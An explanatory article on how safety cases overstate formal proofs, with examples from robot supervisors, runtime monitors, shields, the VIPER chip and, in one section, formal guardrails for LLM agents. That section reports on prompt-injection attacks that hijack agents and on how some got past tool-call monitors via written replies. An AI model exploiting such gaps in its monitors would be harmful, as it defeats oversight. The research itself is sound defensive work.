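# How formal proofs are overstated in safety cases for autonomous systems

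## Safety cases, proofs and the assumptions that join them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators in many hazardous industries ask for one before they let a system operate. The rules for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 also require one.

A safety case can include a mathematical proof that a design obeys a rule in every situation its mathematical description allows. Testing can seldom match that coverage. But the safety case makes claims about the machine that people build, install and use, and even a valid proof about the description may not fully support those claims. This matters most for autonomous systems, which act for long stretches with nobody directing each action, so fewer people are there to catch what the argument missed.

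### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The phrase comes from its standard Def Stan 00-056, as quoted in the ministry's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The same definition ties the case to one application and one environment, so a safety case for a delivery robot in hospital corridors doesn't cover the same robot on a motorway.

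The computer scientist John Rushby works on formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to analyse designs and programs. His paper *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) distinguishes three parts of an assurance case, a term that covers cases for security and other properties as well as safety. The claim states the property at issue, the evidence concerns the system's design and construction, and the argument is that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Each step of the argument justifies one claim from evidence, smaller claims, or both, and the smaller claims need steps of their own.

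*Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) uses a toy example from Michael Holloway of NASA that shows where mathematics enters a safety case. A control system has three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, because these are all the hazards and the system handles each of them. For H2 and H3, the evidence comes from fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. For H1, the evidence is a proof that the hazard cannot arise.

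The proof that the design eliminates H1 establishes a formal result, which is a statement about a precisely defined model that someone has established by mathematical proof or exhaustive computation. The theories, proofs and verified parts that a safety case cites for a system make up the system's formal pedigree. In Rushby's version of the example, the top level of the case contains only a reference to the document that reports the proof and a reviewer's recorded judgement that the document is adequate. Above that point, the argument uses only the short statement that the design eliminates H1. That statement must include any conditions on the proof, or readers of the higher levels will not see them.

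Most of a safety case is inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion only likely. The proof of H1 is deductive, so its conclusion is certain if its premises are true. An example of an inductive step is the one from "we looked for hazards competently" and "we manage every hazard we found" to "we manage every hazard". One accident from a hazard nobody thought of would refute that conclusion. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, points out that an author can make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "we found every hazard", but this only moves the uncertainty into that premise. A safety case that contains a proof is therefore still an inductive argument, and the proof makes at most one of its steps certain.

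The organisation that builds or buys the system usually writes the case. In British defence projects, ASEMS calls for suitably qualified and experienced people to produce the documents and for equally qualified independent people to review them where necessary. It also calls for submission to outside regulators where the project needs their approval. Under the new UN rules, the manufacturer writes the case and a government type-approval authority or designated assessor reviews it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a guide from the law firm Covington. The manufacturer must show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. No theorem proves this, so any proof in such a case will support a much narrower claim several steps below it in the argument.

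Reviewers are not the only people who read safety cases. Graydon lists operators who want to change a procedure, engineers who modify the system years later, and safety staff who monitor it in the field. Few of these people read formal logic. They rely on the prose and, in large projects, often on a summary of it, which the ministry's procedure provides in a separate Safety Case Report. A formal result can thus go through two or three rewordings, each by someone further from the mathematics, before it reaches the person who decides whether to put the system into service.

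### The vocabulary of formal verification

A specification is the formal statement of what a model must do. Graydon gives an example from aviation. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and they should stay off in flight. In symbols:

$$\neg\,\text{on\_grnd} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{threv\_en}$$

Here on_grnd stands for "the aircraft is on the ground", threv_en for "the thrust reversers are enabled", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies". The formula means that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the reversers are not enabled.

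The model is the mathematical description that the proof is about, as distinct from the system people build and use. For the reversers, a very simple model would have three yes-or-no variables (aircraft on the ground, pilot's lever pulled, reversers enabled) and rules for how the controller moves from one combination to the next.

In model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach and compares each with the specification. The small reverser model has at most eight states. The checker either finds that no reachable state breaks the rule or prints a sequence of steps leading to one that does. Realistic models have vast or infinite numbers of states, so the tools need cleverer methods than visiting them one at a time. The tools are still meant to cover all of them, whereas an informal analysis would follow only the paths that looked interesting.

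Theorem proving derives its conclusion from the model's definition by logical inference. To prove the reverser rule for a controller that may run for ever, one shows that the rule holds at power-up and that no single step of the controller can break it. In a machine-checked proof, software has verified every inference, so nobody has to trust a mathematician's claim that a step is obvious. PVS, a verification system from Rushby's laboratory at SRI International, does this kind of checking. Rushby reports that theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments of his that he had thought beyond doubt.

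However, no proof checker can find an error that comes from using one word in two senses. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional firm called the Desert Bank. Given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a logic program will conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Every inference is valid, but "bank" has a different meaning in each premise, and the program has only the symbol to work with.

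The reverser rule has the same weak point. Plain English connects the symbol on_grnd to an aircraft. The controller on a real aircraft relies on a signal that the aircraft is on the ground, perhaps from switches that close when the wheels bear weight. If a switch sticks closed, the controller can follow the rule exactly and still enable the reversers in flight.

### From the model to the machine

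Something has to connect the theorem to the aircraft, and Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the connection in one line. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, and they needed the definition for a survey of the assumptions behind published guarantees. With $u = (w, e, m, x)$, the relation is:

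$$\big[\,(m, x) \models \hat{G} \;\text{ and }\; u \models A\,\big] \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e) \models G$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the model.
- $x$ stands for the offline artifacts, things that exist before the system operates and that the analysis uses, such as training data, calibration logs or a pre-trained neural network.
- $w$ is the real system.
- $e$ is the environment the system meets in operation: weather, lighting, network delays, the behaviour of people nearby.
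- $u$ is all four together, one particular pairing of a design-time description with a real system in a real setting.
- $\hat{G}$ is the abstract guarantee, a property that the model and its artifacts either have or lack.
- $A$ is the assumption, or all the assumptions taken together, a condition on the whole of $u$.
- $G$ is the operational guarantee, a property that the real system either has or lacks in its environment.
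- $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Rightarrow$ again means "implies".

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this model, system and environment together, then the deployed system has the operational guarantee.

For the reversers, $\hat{G}$ is the formula about on_grnd and threv_en, and $G$ is the statement that the reversers on this aircraft never come on in flight. $A$ must include at least the assumptions that the on-ground signal is present only when the wheels are on the ground, that the installed software behaves as the model does, and that the reversers stay off unless the controller enables them.

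The proof establishes only the $(m, x) \models \hat{G}$ part of the formula. A computer can check it without an aircraft, and the result will be as certain as anything in engineering. But $A$ involves $w$ and $e$, so showing that it is true takes measurements, tests, inspections, operating rules or monitoring in service, and further work on the model cannot replace these. Rushby therefore recommends proving that the design works given the assumptions, then separately assessing how likely the assumptions are to hold. He adds that formal verification has the benefit of forcing engineers to write the assumptions down precisely, which they often fail to do in informal arguments.

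Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable, meaning that some configurations meet it and others violate it. "We assume the environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, since no observation would count against it. They give a better example from Yang and Ozay's work on controllers that sometimes lose sensor readings. The safety proof holds only if no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in any window of a fixed length, which an engineer can check by counting. Another common assumption is that operational data follow the same statistical distribution as the data the designers used to train and calibrate the model. This assumption draws on all four parts of $u$.

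Because the formula includes $e$, the same proof can carry over to an aircraft on one day and not on another, with no change to the software. If $A$ is false, $G$ may still be true. The reversers may well stay off in flight for years with a faulty switch, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but the formula requires the assumptions to be jointly sufficient once $\hat{G}$ is proved. If a list leaves one out, every assumption on it can still be necessary and the proof of $\hat{G}$ will still go through, yet the implication can be false. People therefore have to judge whether the list is complete, much as they do with a list of hazards.

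### Four ways to outrun a formal result

A safety case overstates a proof when it claims more than the proof establishes. The claim may have a broader scope, omit assumptions, describe the system at a different level or state a stronger numerical result. This can happen even when the theorem is correct and the writer is acting in good faith, since ordinary summarising is enough to cause it.

A claim exceeds a proven result in scope when it covers properties or situations that the theorem does not. The reverser rule forbids only one thing, so a controller that never enabled the reversers would satisfy it, but would leave the pilot without them on a short wet runway. "The reverser logic is correct" is therefore a much broader claim than the theorem supports. Many safety proofs also hold only if the system starts within a declared set of initial states, and Li and colleagues warn that users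 may then assume the property holds globally, which nobody has shown.

The usual problem with assumptions is that they get left out. For example, a summary of "The controller keeps the reversers off in flight, provided the on-ground signal is accurate" omits the condition about the signal. Graydon argues that having software check the formal parts of a case while people review the rest is not enough to prevent this, because false assumptions can go unnoticed behind premises that look purely technical. His example is a set of program execution times measured on the assumption that nothing ever interrupts the program. A valid proof can use these figures as premises, but its conclusion is unsupported in a system where interruptions do occur. Only a person who looks at how the argument uses the figures will notice the problem.

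A theorem is about a system at one level of description. Source code, compiled code, a processor, wiring, sensors and mechanical parts separate an algorithm on paper from a moving vehicle, and a proof at one level does not automatically hold at the next one down. Graydon notes that source code is itself a formal specification for the software, so even a proof that the code meets its specification relates one formal text to another. Such a proof removes a whole class of programming errors, but a claim about the vehicle needs further evidence for each level in between.

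Numerical strength is at stake when the result or the claim involves probability. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers who derive a guarantee from data report two margins with it. Let $p$ be the probability that the property holds on a single run of the system. The guarantee then reads:

$$P(p \geq 1 - \alpha) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The outer probability $P$ accounts for randomness in collecting the data. The margin $\alpha$ allows for runs that fail, and $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative set of data. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\delta$ is 0.05 and engineers repeated the data collection many times, then in at least 95% of the repetitions the property would hold on at least 99% of runs. The claim "the property holds on 99% of runs" omits $\delta$, and "the system has the property" omits both numbers. The opposite mistake is to attach a number to a theorem that contains none. In Holloway's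 example, a catastrophic hazard may occur with a probability of at most one in a million per year. A proof about a model cannot by itself support that figure, because it does not establish how often its assumptions fail.

A single sentence can overstate a proof in several ways. "We have proved the thrust reversers safe" claims general safety when the proof covered one rule, doesn't mention the sensors, and refers to the hardware when the proof was about a model. A more careful version would say that in every reachable state of the controller model, the reversers stay disabled while the on-ground signal is absent. It would then cite separate evidence that the signal matches the actual state of the wheels, that the installed software matches the model, and that the reversers respond only to the controller. This version is longer, but a reviewer can check each part against a document.

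## What a proof about a state machine guarantees

The thrust-reverser controller is a small state machine. It is always in one of a few states, and each new input determines the next one. Supervisory software for robots often has the same form, as do some of the guards that developers now put around AI agents. A proof about a state machine can cover runs of any length, which makes it attractive evidence for a safety case. But it covers them only as sequences of states and inputs, so it doesn't show that a robot's physical parts, such as its brakes and sensors, work correctly.

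### Searching every reachable state

A finite automaton is the mathematical form of a state machine. Its definition has five parts, $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$:

- $Q$ is a finite set of states.
- $\Sigma$ is a finite set of inputs.
- $\delta$ gives the next state for each state and input.
- $q_0$ is the starting state.
- $F$ is a set of accepting states.

The automaton accepts a sequence of inputs if the sequence takes it from $q_0$ to a state in $F$. An automaton can therefore define a class of behaviour, such as every sequence in which something forbidden happens.

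Take an invented example. A warehouse robot has a supervisor, a small program that can override the navigation software. It has two modes, Drive and Stop, and runs once per tick, a short fixed interval. Its only input is a "person within 2 m" signal from a detector. If the signal is on, the supervisor is in Stop at the next tick, and otherwise it is in Drive. The engineers want to prove that Stop always follows the signal. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is:

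$$\mathbf{G}\,(p \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,s)$$

Here $p$ stands for "the signal is on", $s$ for "the supervisor is in Stop", $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next tick". A model checker handles this in four steps:

1. Build the automaton of the system, which here has the two states Drive and Stop.
2. Build an automaton of the forbidden behaviour. It needs three states: Clear (the signal was off at the last tick), Alert (the signal was on at the last tick) and Violation. It moves from Alert to Violation if the supervisor is not in Stop, and Violation is its only accepting state.
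3. Combine the two by running them side by side. A combined state is a pair, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 of them.
4. Start from the pair (Drive, Clear), follow every possible input, and repeat from each new pair until no more appear. A pair that contains Violation means that the system can break the rule.

For this supervisor the search reaches only two of the six pairs:

| Current pair | Next pair if the signal is off | Next pair if the signal is on |
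|---|---|---|
| Drive, Clear | Drive, Clear | Stop, Alert |
| Stop, Alert | Drive, Clear | Stop, Alert |

Neither row contains Violation, so the rule holds, and the two rows are the entire proof. Now suppose a programmer adds a Dock mode that ignores the signal until the robot reaches its charger. The search would then find and print a path to Violation in which the robot starts docking, a person appears, and the robot is still docking at the next tick.

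Automata theory supplies two facts about this procedure. The search terminates, because there are finitely many pairs and it expands each one only once. It is also exhaustive, because a violating run of any length would have to pass through pairs that the search has visited. (For rules about what must eventually happen, the checker looks for a reachable loop in which it never does.)

Both facts are also true of the supervisor with the docking fault. The theory guarantees that the search will correctly determine whether a finite model satisfies a rule. The reviewer of a safety case therefore learns nothing about a robot from the claim that its supervisor is "founded on automata theory". The reviewer needs the specific model, the rule it was checked against and the result of the search.

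Practical models are larger, though often still manageable. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a supervisor for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The checker found no deadlock in the model's 209 states. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of a mail-delivery robot whose diagram has only 8 states. Counting each combination of values for variables such as position and battery charge as a separate state brings the total to 643,972, and each check took about 40 seconds on an ordinary computer.

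### Clocks and physical motion

A tick has no length in a finite automaton. A timed automaton adds clocks, which all run at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero or carry a condition such as "the clock shows at most 0.2 seconds". With a clock, the engineers could replace "at the next tick" with an actual deadline. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so a plain search would never finish. The standard solution groups clock values that allow the same sequences of transitions, which leaves a finite number of groups to search.

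A hybrid automaton adds quantities that change continuously, with equations for how they change in each state. In Drive, the warehouse robot's position would change by 1.5 metres every second. In Stop, its speed would fall steadily to zero. A model needs this much detail to represent a stopping distance. This added detail also means that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. Tools therefore restrict the equations they accept, compute a larger region than the system can reach, or rely on a person to guide the proof. Researchers have used these methods to prove results about aircraft collision avoidance in hybrid models, under assumptions about how the aircraft fly.

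Time in a model must also be matched to real time on the machine. Yan and colleagues formalise a requirement that a robot record an obstacle's location "within one time unit", which becomes one "round" in the formal version. The check can show that the model meets this deadline. Engineers must take measurements on the robot to find out how many milliseconds a round lasts and whether the processor always finishes in time.

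### The warehouse robot after its proof

Suppose the company deploys the original supervisor, without the docking fault. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s from the signal to the start of braking, and then slows at 1.5 m/s². After the signal it goes on for:

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 \text{ m}$$

If a person is standing 2 m ahead when the signal comes on, the robot stops 0.95 m away from them. If the person is instead walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s from the same distance, they would cover 1.68 m in the 1.2 s the robot takes to stop, so the two would collide before it came to rest. The engineers' proof holds in both cases, because the supervisor is in Stop at the next tick.

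The detector also misses 1 person in 1,000, which at 500 encounters a day is an average of one miss every two days. When it misses someone, the signal stays off and the robot keeps driving at full speed. The rule still holds, because "if the signal is on, then Stop follows" is true whenever the signal is off.

A manager might summarise the proof as "the robot never drives within 2 m of a person". That claim is false, although the theorem is still true. The theorem is about a signal and a software mode, whereas the summary is about a person and the robot's physical motion. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the engineers have proved $\hat{G}$, but $A$ includes two conditions that fail. The signal does not always come on when a person is near, and the robot does not stop moving the moment it enters Stop.

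No further proof about the supervisor would fix either problem. To stop 2 m short of a person, the robot would need the detector's signal at 3.05 m if the person were standing still, and at 4.73 m if they were walking towards it. These distances depend on brake tests with a full load on the actual floor. The missed detections need a separate argument, perhaps based on a second sensor that is unlikely to miss the same people. A safety case can fairly cite the proof as removing one possible cause of an accident, a supervisor that receives the signal and fails to act on it.

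### From checked models to safety cases

Yan and colleagues have automated much of the path from a requirement to an entry in a safety case. They use RoboChart, a language for drawing a robot's software as communicating state machines with a precise mathematical meaning. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a fixed sentence pattern, which takes 5 to 10 minutes. Software turns the sentence into a formal statement, an existing model checker or theorem prover checks it against the RoboChart model, and another program attaches the result to the right claim in the safety case. If the model changes, the engineers can rerun the checks and replace the old evidence. Failed checks also go into the safety case, so that it does not keep claims the latest model no longer supports.

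The running example is a robot that searches for dangerous gas and must, as its first requirement, drop a flag if it detects some. In the sentence pattern, this becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen". The arrival of a message called stop now represents the detection of gas. A successful check shows that the model responds to this message with a flag event. It doesn't show that the robot's artificial nose responds to gas or that the flag falls, because both depend on hardware outside the model.

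Another requirement is that "the chemical detector shall be deadlock-free", meaning it never reaches a point where nothing more can happen. The formal version covers only Movement, one of the robot's two state machines. Two machines that are each free of deadlock can still block one another if each waits for a message from the other, so the check does not establish that the whole detector is deadlock-free.

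The gap is larger for the mail-delivery robot. The top requirement is that the robot shall deliver the mail, and three software requirements support it. One is that "there is a path through which the robot will not get stuck". A robot that got stuck on every run but one would satisfy this. Another requires the probability of running out of power at each office to be below 0.5. There are eight offices, so the robot could meet that limit at every one and still be certain to run out of power somewhere. The checks may be faultless, but the argument from their results to the top requirement is weak, and a green tick beside each requirement makes this harder to notice.

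The claims in these cases have the form "Requirement R1 is implemented", but no step in the workflow involves examining the robot's code. Yan and colleagues assume that the model is valid, and mostly reuse models validated in earlier work. A safety case that adopts their method would need separate evidence that the installed program behaves like the model.

Mistakes can also enter when someone translates a formula back into English. For the nuclear inspection robot, Abeywickrama and colleagues list a property with the description that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is:

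$$P \geq 1\;[\,\mathbf{F}\,(\text{rad} = 1 \wedge \text{sw} = 1)\,]$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, and sw = 1 means Caution mode. The formula requires that, with probability 1, both conditions hold at the same moment at least once in the run. A robot could satisfy it early in a mission and then ignore every later warning. To match the description, the formula would have to begin with "always" and require Caution mode after each warning. A reviewer who read only the description could not notice the difference.

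### Monitors and the code that runs them

Engineers can also use an automaton as a runtime monitor, which is software that checks whether a stated condition still holds while the system operates. A tool compiles a temporal-logic formula into an automaton, which then processes events as they happen. For the warehouse rule, engineers could use the three-state automaton of forbidden behaviour, with an alarm that sounds when it reaches Violation. Engineers can monitor a system that is too complicated to verify, and can also use a monitor to check the assumptions of a proof.

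A monitor can report violations of some rules only when the session ends, which may be too late to help. For example, the rule "every refund gets a confirmation eventually" cannot be violated while the session is open, because the confirmation may still come. Every monitor also depends on its inputs. If the system fails to detect a person, the monitor receives no event and raises no alarm.

The monitor is also a program and may contain errors. Copilot is a language for writing monitors, used at NASA among other places, and its compiler turns a short specification into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the generated C code does what the specification requires.

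A small example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. CopilotVerifier treats the specification and the C program as two state machines. It uses five small proofs to show that they start in matching states. It uses another 44 to show that one step from any pair of matching states leads to another matching pair, that both versions trigger the heating commands at the same times with the same values, and that the C code never reads outside its memory. Together, these proofs establish that the two versions behave alike for any sequence of temperatures.

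The tool found faults in the Copilot compiler. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, where the specification gave 0. The developers have fixed all the errors it found. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team's supporting evidence combined the proof with randomised tests of crashes, running time and memory use.

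Scott and colleagues are explicit about where the guarantee ends. They separate verification, which asks whether the code matches the specification, from validation, which asks whether the specification expresses what people wanted, and CopilotVerifier does only the former. It also relies on several conditions:

- The proof covers the program as the Clang compiler translates it with optimisation switched off. Engineers who install an optimised version are trusting Clang to preserve its behaviour.
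- The functions that respond to an alarm come from the user, and the proof assumes that they do not corrupt the monitor's memory.
- By default, the tool checks that both versions apply the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, without analysing the arithmetic itself.

In a larger test, the tool verified a monitor that warns a drone when another aircraft comes too close. The proof shows that the C code raises the warning exactly when the specification requires it. The positions and speeds of both aircraft come from outside the monitor, so a faulty position reading can suppress a warning even if the code has no errors.

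### Shields for learned policies

A shield goes further than a monitor by blocking actions. It sits between a learned policy, such as a neural network trained to drive by trial and error, and the machine it controls. To compute a shield, a tool models control as a game in which the controller chooses actions and the environment determines what happens next. The tool finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in those states.

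This makes a shield depend on its model of the environment, known in classical methods as the safety abstraction. *RECREG* (2026), a work on shielding in unknown environments, describes it as the minimum of the environment's dynamics needed to guarantee safety. For the warehouse robot, it would have to include distance and speed. A shield that tracked only whether the signal was on would permit full speed until a person was 2 m away, too late for the robot to stop outside that distance. A shield that tracked distance and speed would act earlier, if the distances were right and its command reached the brakes on time.

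The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designers know. *RECREG* guarantees safety from the start of training if it has the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes. Without any model of those outcomes, it guarantees only that its estimates of the danger converge. For a version that uses a neural network's predictions, the guarantee holds only if those predictions are well calibrated. The statement "The policy runs behind a formally derived shield" could describe any of these three guarantees.

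The model that the tool analyses also differs from the system that receives the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield on a finite abstraction and deploys it on an original system that may have infinitely many states. A mapping assigns each real state to an abstract one, and the guarantee depends on that mapping. If wet and dry floors were mapped to one abstract state with the dry floor's braking distance, the shield would permit actions that are unsafe on a wet floor.

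Some shields allow a set amount of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a simulated world where an agent could slip into lava. Both shields kept violations low but did not eliminate them, while an unshielded agent kept having accidents throughout training. A safety case that calls an agent "shielded" should therefore state the threshold.

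### Guardrails for AI agents

Since late 2025, researchers have applied the same methods to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a refund system or an airline's booking database. Each call is a discrete event, so rules like "authenticate the customer before showing an order" translate easily into temporal logic. Timing is less of a problem than on a robot, because a proposed call can wait until the check finishes.

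Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, prove the most direct guarantee of these systems. Theirs, called Agent-C, uses a general-purpose logic solver in place of an automaton. Let $\tau$ be the calls so far, $\Psi$ the rules and $c$ the next call that Agent-C lets through. Their soundness theorem is:

$$\tau \vdash \Psi \;\Rightarrow\; (\tau \text{ followed by } c) \vdash \Psi$$

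Here, a sequence "complies with" the rules, written $\vdash$, if at least one continuation of it would satisfy them. After an agent opens a file that it must later close, the sequence complies because the agent could still close it. A second theorem covers only complete runs that end with a marker showing that the agent may safely finish. Runs that end with an error marker may leave required calls undone. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the tools' data while the agent works. In a shop where staff and software edit the same orders, someone would have to prevent such changes.

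Within those limits, the results are strong. In simulated retail and airline tasks, compliance with the tool-use rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks.

A theorem about a guardrail may concern something other than safety. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles rules into finite automata that can either block calls live or score a recording afterwards. Each rule separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee about the agent. Proposition 1 applies to complete recordings in which the assumption held, and to guarantees whose violation always becomes certain at some point during the run. For these, the final score is a failure exactly when the verdict at some earlier point was already a failure. This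 shows that the two uses of a rule agree, but not that the rule is adequate or that a supervised agent is safe.

The proof also concerns exact verdicts, while the live monitor uses a faster method. Every violation this method reports is real, but the report can come after the call that made the violation unavoidable. In tests on customer-service procedures, ContrAgent still raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, with almost no loss on permitted ones. In replays of recorded attacks where hidden text tries to hijack an agent, it cut the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some worked through the agent's written reply, which a check on tool calls does not cover.

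*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a short program, and a tool converts the program into a finite-state machine and searches it for violations. If the tool finds one, the agent receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. The tool allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan but should not overlook a violation because a loop ran longer than expected. A pass covers the order of calls and the labels on their data, such as whether a recipient's address came from a trusted source. A separate system checks rules about the actual values when the plan runs.

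Written policy must also be translated into logic. In MENTOR, a shield for agents that follow company manuals, language models draft the formulas and test them against example cases. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) write in *MENTOR* that success in this process "does not prove that it captures every requirement correctly". While the agent works, another language model converts free-text results into labels. If a manual forbids flights under 500 km and this model mislabels a 400 km trip, the shield will apply its rules correctly and still allow the flight.

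Anand and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded at a task in all five attempts. In a healthcare test, the shield raised this rate from 0% to 85% for the small model Llama 3.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 26%, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

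## A proof of a design cited for a chip: the VIPER microprocessor

In the late 1980s, British organisations advertised the VIPER microprocessor as having a mathematical proof of correctness. John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw designed VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. They intended it for jobs in which a computer fault could kill people, such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. The formal proofs covered only the more abstract descriptions of the processor, not the circuit that the manufacturers built.

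The designers had good reasons for wanting a proof. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that nobody can test every combination of inputs and internal states in a complex computer system, and that running three copies side by side doesn't help if all three share a design error. To keep VIPER simple enough to analyse, the team gave it a small set of instructions and left out interrupts, which are outside signals that make a processor break off its current task. VIPER also halted when it detected an error, such as an illegal instruction or memory that took too long to respond.

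### From instruction set to silicon

The team described VIPER at four levels, each more detailed than the last, with the chip itself as a fifth:

- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers that a programmer can see.
- The major-state machine breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading from memory.
- The block model divides the processor into units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), which does sums and comparisons.
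- The gate-level design lists the logic gates and their connections, in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chips.
- The chip is the physical device.

Each level was supposed to implement the one above it. Proving all the links between the first four levels would show that the gates carry out the instructions as specified.

The top-level specification is a function called NEXT:

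$$\text{NEXT}(ram, p, a, x, y, b, stop) = (ram', p', a', x', y', b', stop')$$

Here $ram$ is the memory, $p$ is the address of the next instruction, $a$, $x$ and $y$ are registers, $b$ is a one-bit flag and $stop$ records whether the processor has halted. The primed symbols are the values after one instruction. The function has no input from outside the processor, so it cannot represent an operator pressing reset or a memory that fails to respond. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who did most of the formal proof work on VIPER, concludes in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) that no proof against this specification can show that VIPER resets or times out acceptably. The time-out, one of the features meant to make VIPER safe, was therefore outside the scope of every proof.

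NASA commissioned an independent review of the VIPER work from Computational Logic, a Texan firm that specialised in verification. The resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) says that RSRE knew about these omissions. Including time-outs would have required a notion of time, and the team was not confident about extending its method that far. The proof of the FM8502, a processor that Hunt had worked on, shows that it was possible. That proof covers unpredictable resets and memory delays, which the specification represents with an extra parameter.

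Brock and Hunt also found that the specification defines addition on strings of 32 bits but never defines the signed integers that such strings normally represent. A programmer therefore cannot use the specification to state or prove that a VIPER program correctly adds two signed integers whenever the overflow flag stays off.

### The finished proof

Cullyer first linked the top two levels with a pencil-and-paper proof, which took three weeks. RSRE then hired Cohn's group to produce a machine-checked version in HOL, a theorem-proving system developed at Cambridge. The machine-checked proof took six months and more than a million inference steps.

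The extra effort led Cohn to discover that the major-state machine was wrong and that Cullyer's proof was therefore invalid. One error was in the check for illegal instructions, which examined the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The HOL proof succeeded once the specifications were corrected. Brock and Hunt call it the most satisfying formal work on VIPER.

The proof also established rather little. Both descriptions represent the ALU by the same formal expression, which the proof never evaluates. It shows only that the two descriptions send the same data to the ALU and put the result in the same place. The proof would still hold if the expression described an ALU that subtracted when it should add. Cohn herself writes that this result "does not actually ensure very much" and that nobody could usefully call VIPER verified on the basis of it.

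None of the specification errors appeared in the manufactured chips. The chips were already in production when Cohn started on the major-state machine, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents. The absence of these errors was good for VIPER's users, but it weakened the proof as evidence. If mistakes in the specification didn't carry over to the chips, a correct specification gives little assurance that the chips are correct. Cohn sees this weak connection between designer, verifier and manufacturer as a reason to ask how much security verification added at the time.

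### The unfinished block-level proof

By the time Cohn began on the block model, the chips were already on the market as verified devices. She skipped the major-state machine and tried, in three stages, to link the block model directly to the top-level specification, which would have extended the proof to the arithmetic.

First, Cohn needed a complete formal description of the block model. RSRE had supplied formulas for the individual blocks, but only a drawing and some text to show how they connected. She combined these partly by guesswork, for example by matching the names of lines in the drawing to names in the formulas. In her first attempt, she swapped two line names. She derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description and noticed the mistake only later, by chance.

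Second, she derived how each instruction affects the registers in the block model. The derivation took several million inferences and assumed that no reset arrives while VIPER is processing an instruction, that the time-out counter is not at its maximum when the instruction starts, and that the processor is not signalling an error. These assumptions are reasonable, and a formal theorem states them explicitly, but Cohn worried about informal summaries and advertisements, where they are easy to overlook.

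Cohn did not complete the third stage, which was to show that these effects match the top-level specification. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), she describes the proof as "partially completed".

Addition shows what remained to do. At the top level, VIPER copies the leftmost bit of each 32-bit word to make a 33rd bit, adds the two longer words and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. In the block model, it adds the original words and again keeps the lowest 32 bits. Let $a$ and $b$ be the words read as non-negative whole numbers, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ their leftmost bits. The extra bits add $2^{32}s_a$ and $2^{32}s_b$, and keeping the lowest 32 bits removes every multiple of $2^{32}$. The results therefore agree:

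$$(a + 2^{32}s_a) + (b + 2^{32}s_b) \equiv a + b \pmod{2^{32}}$$

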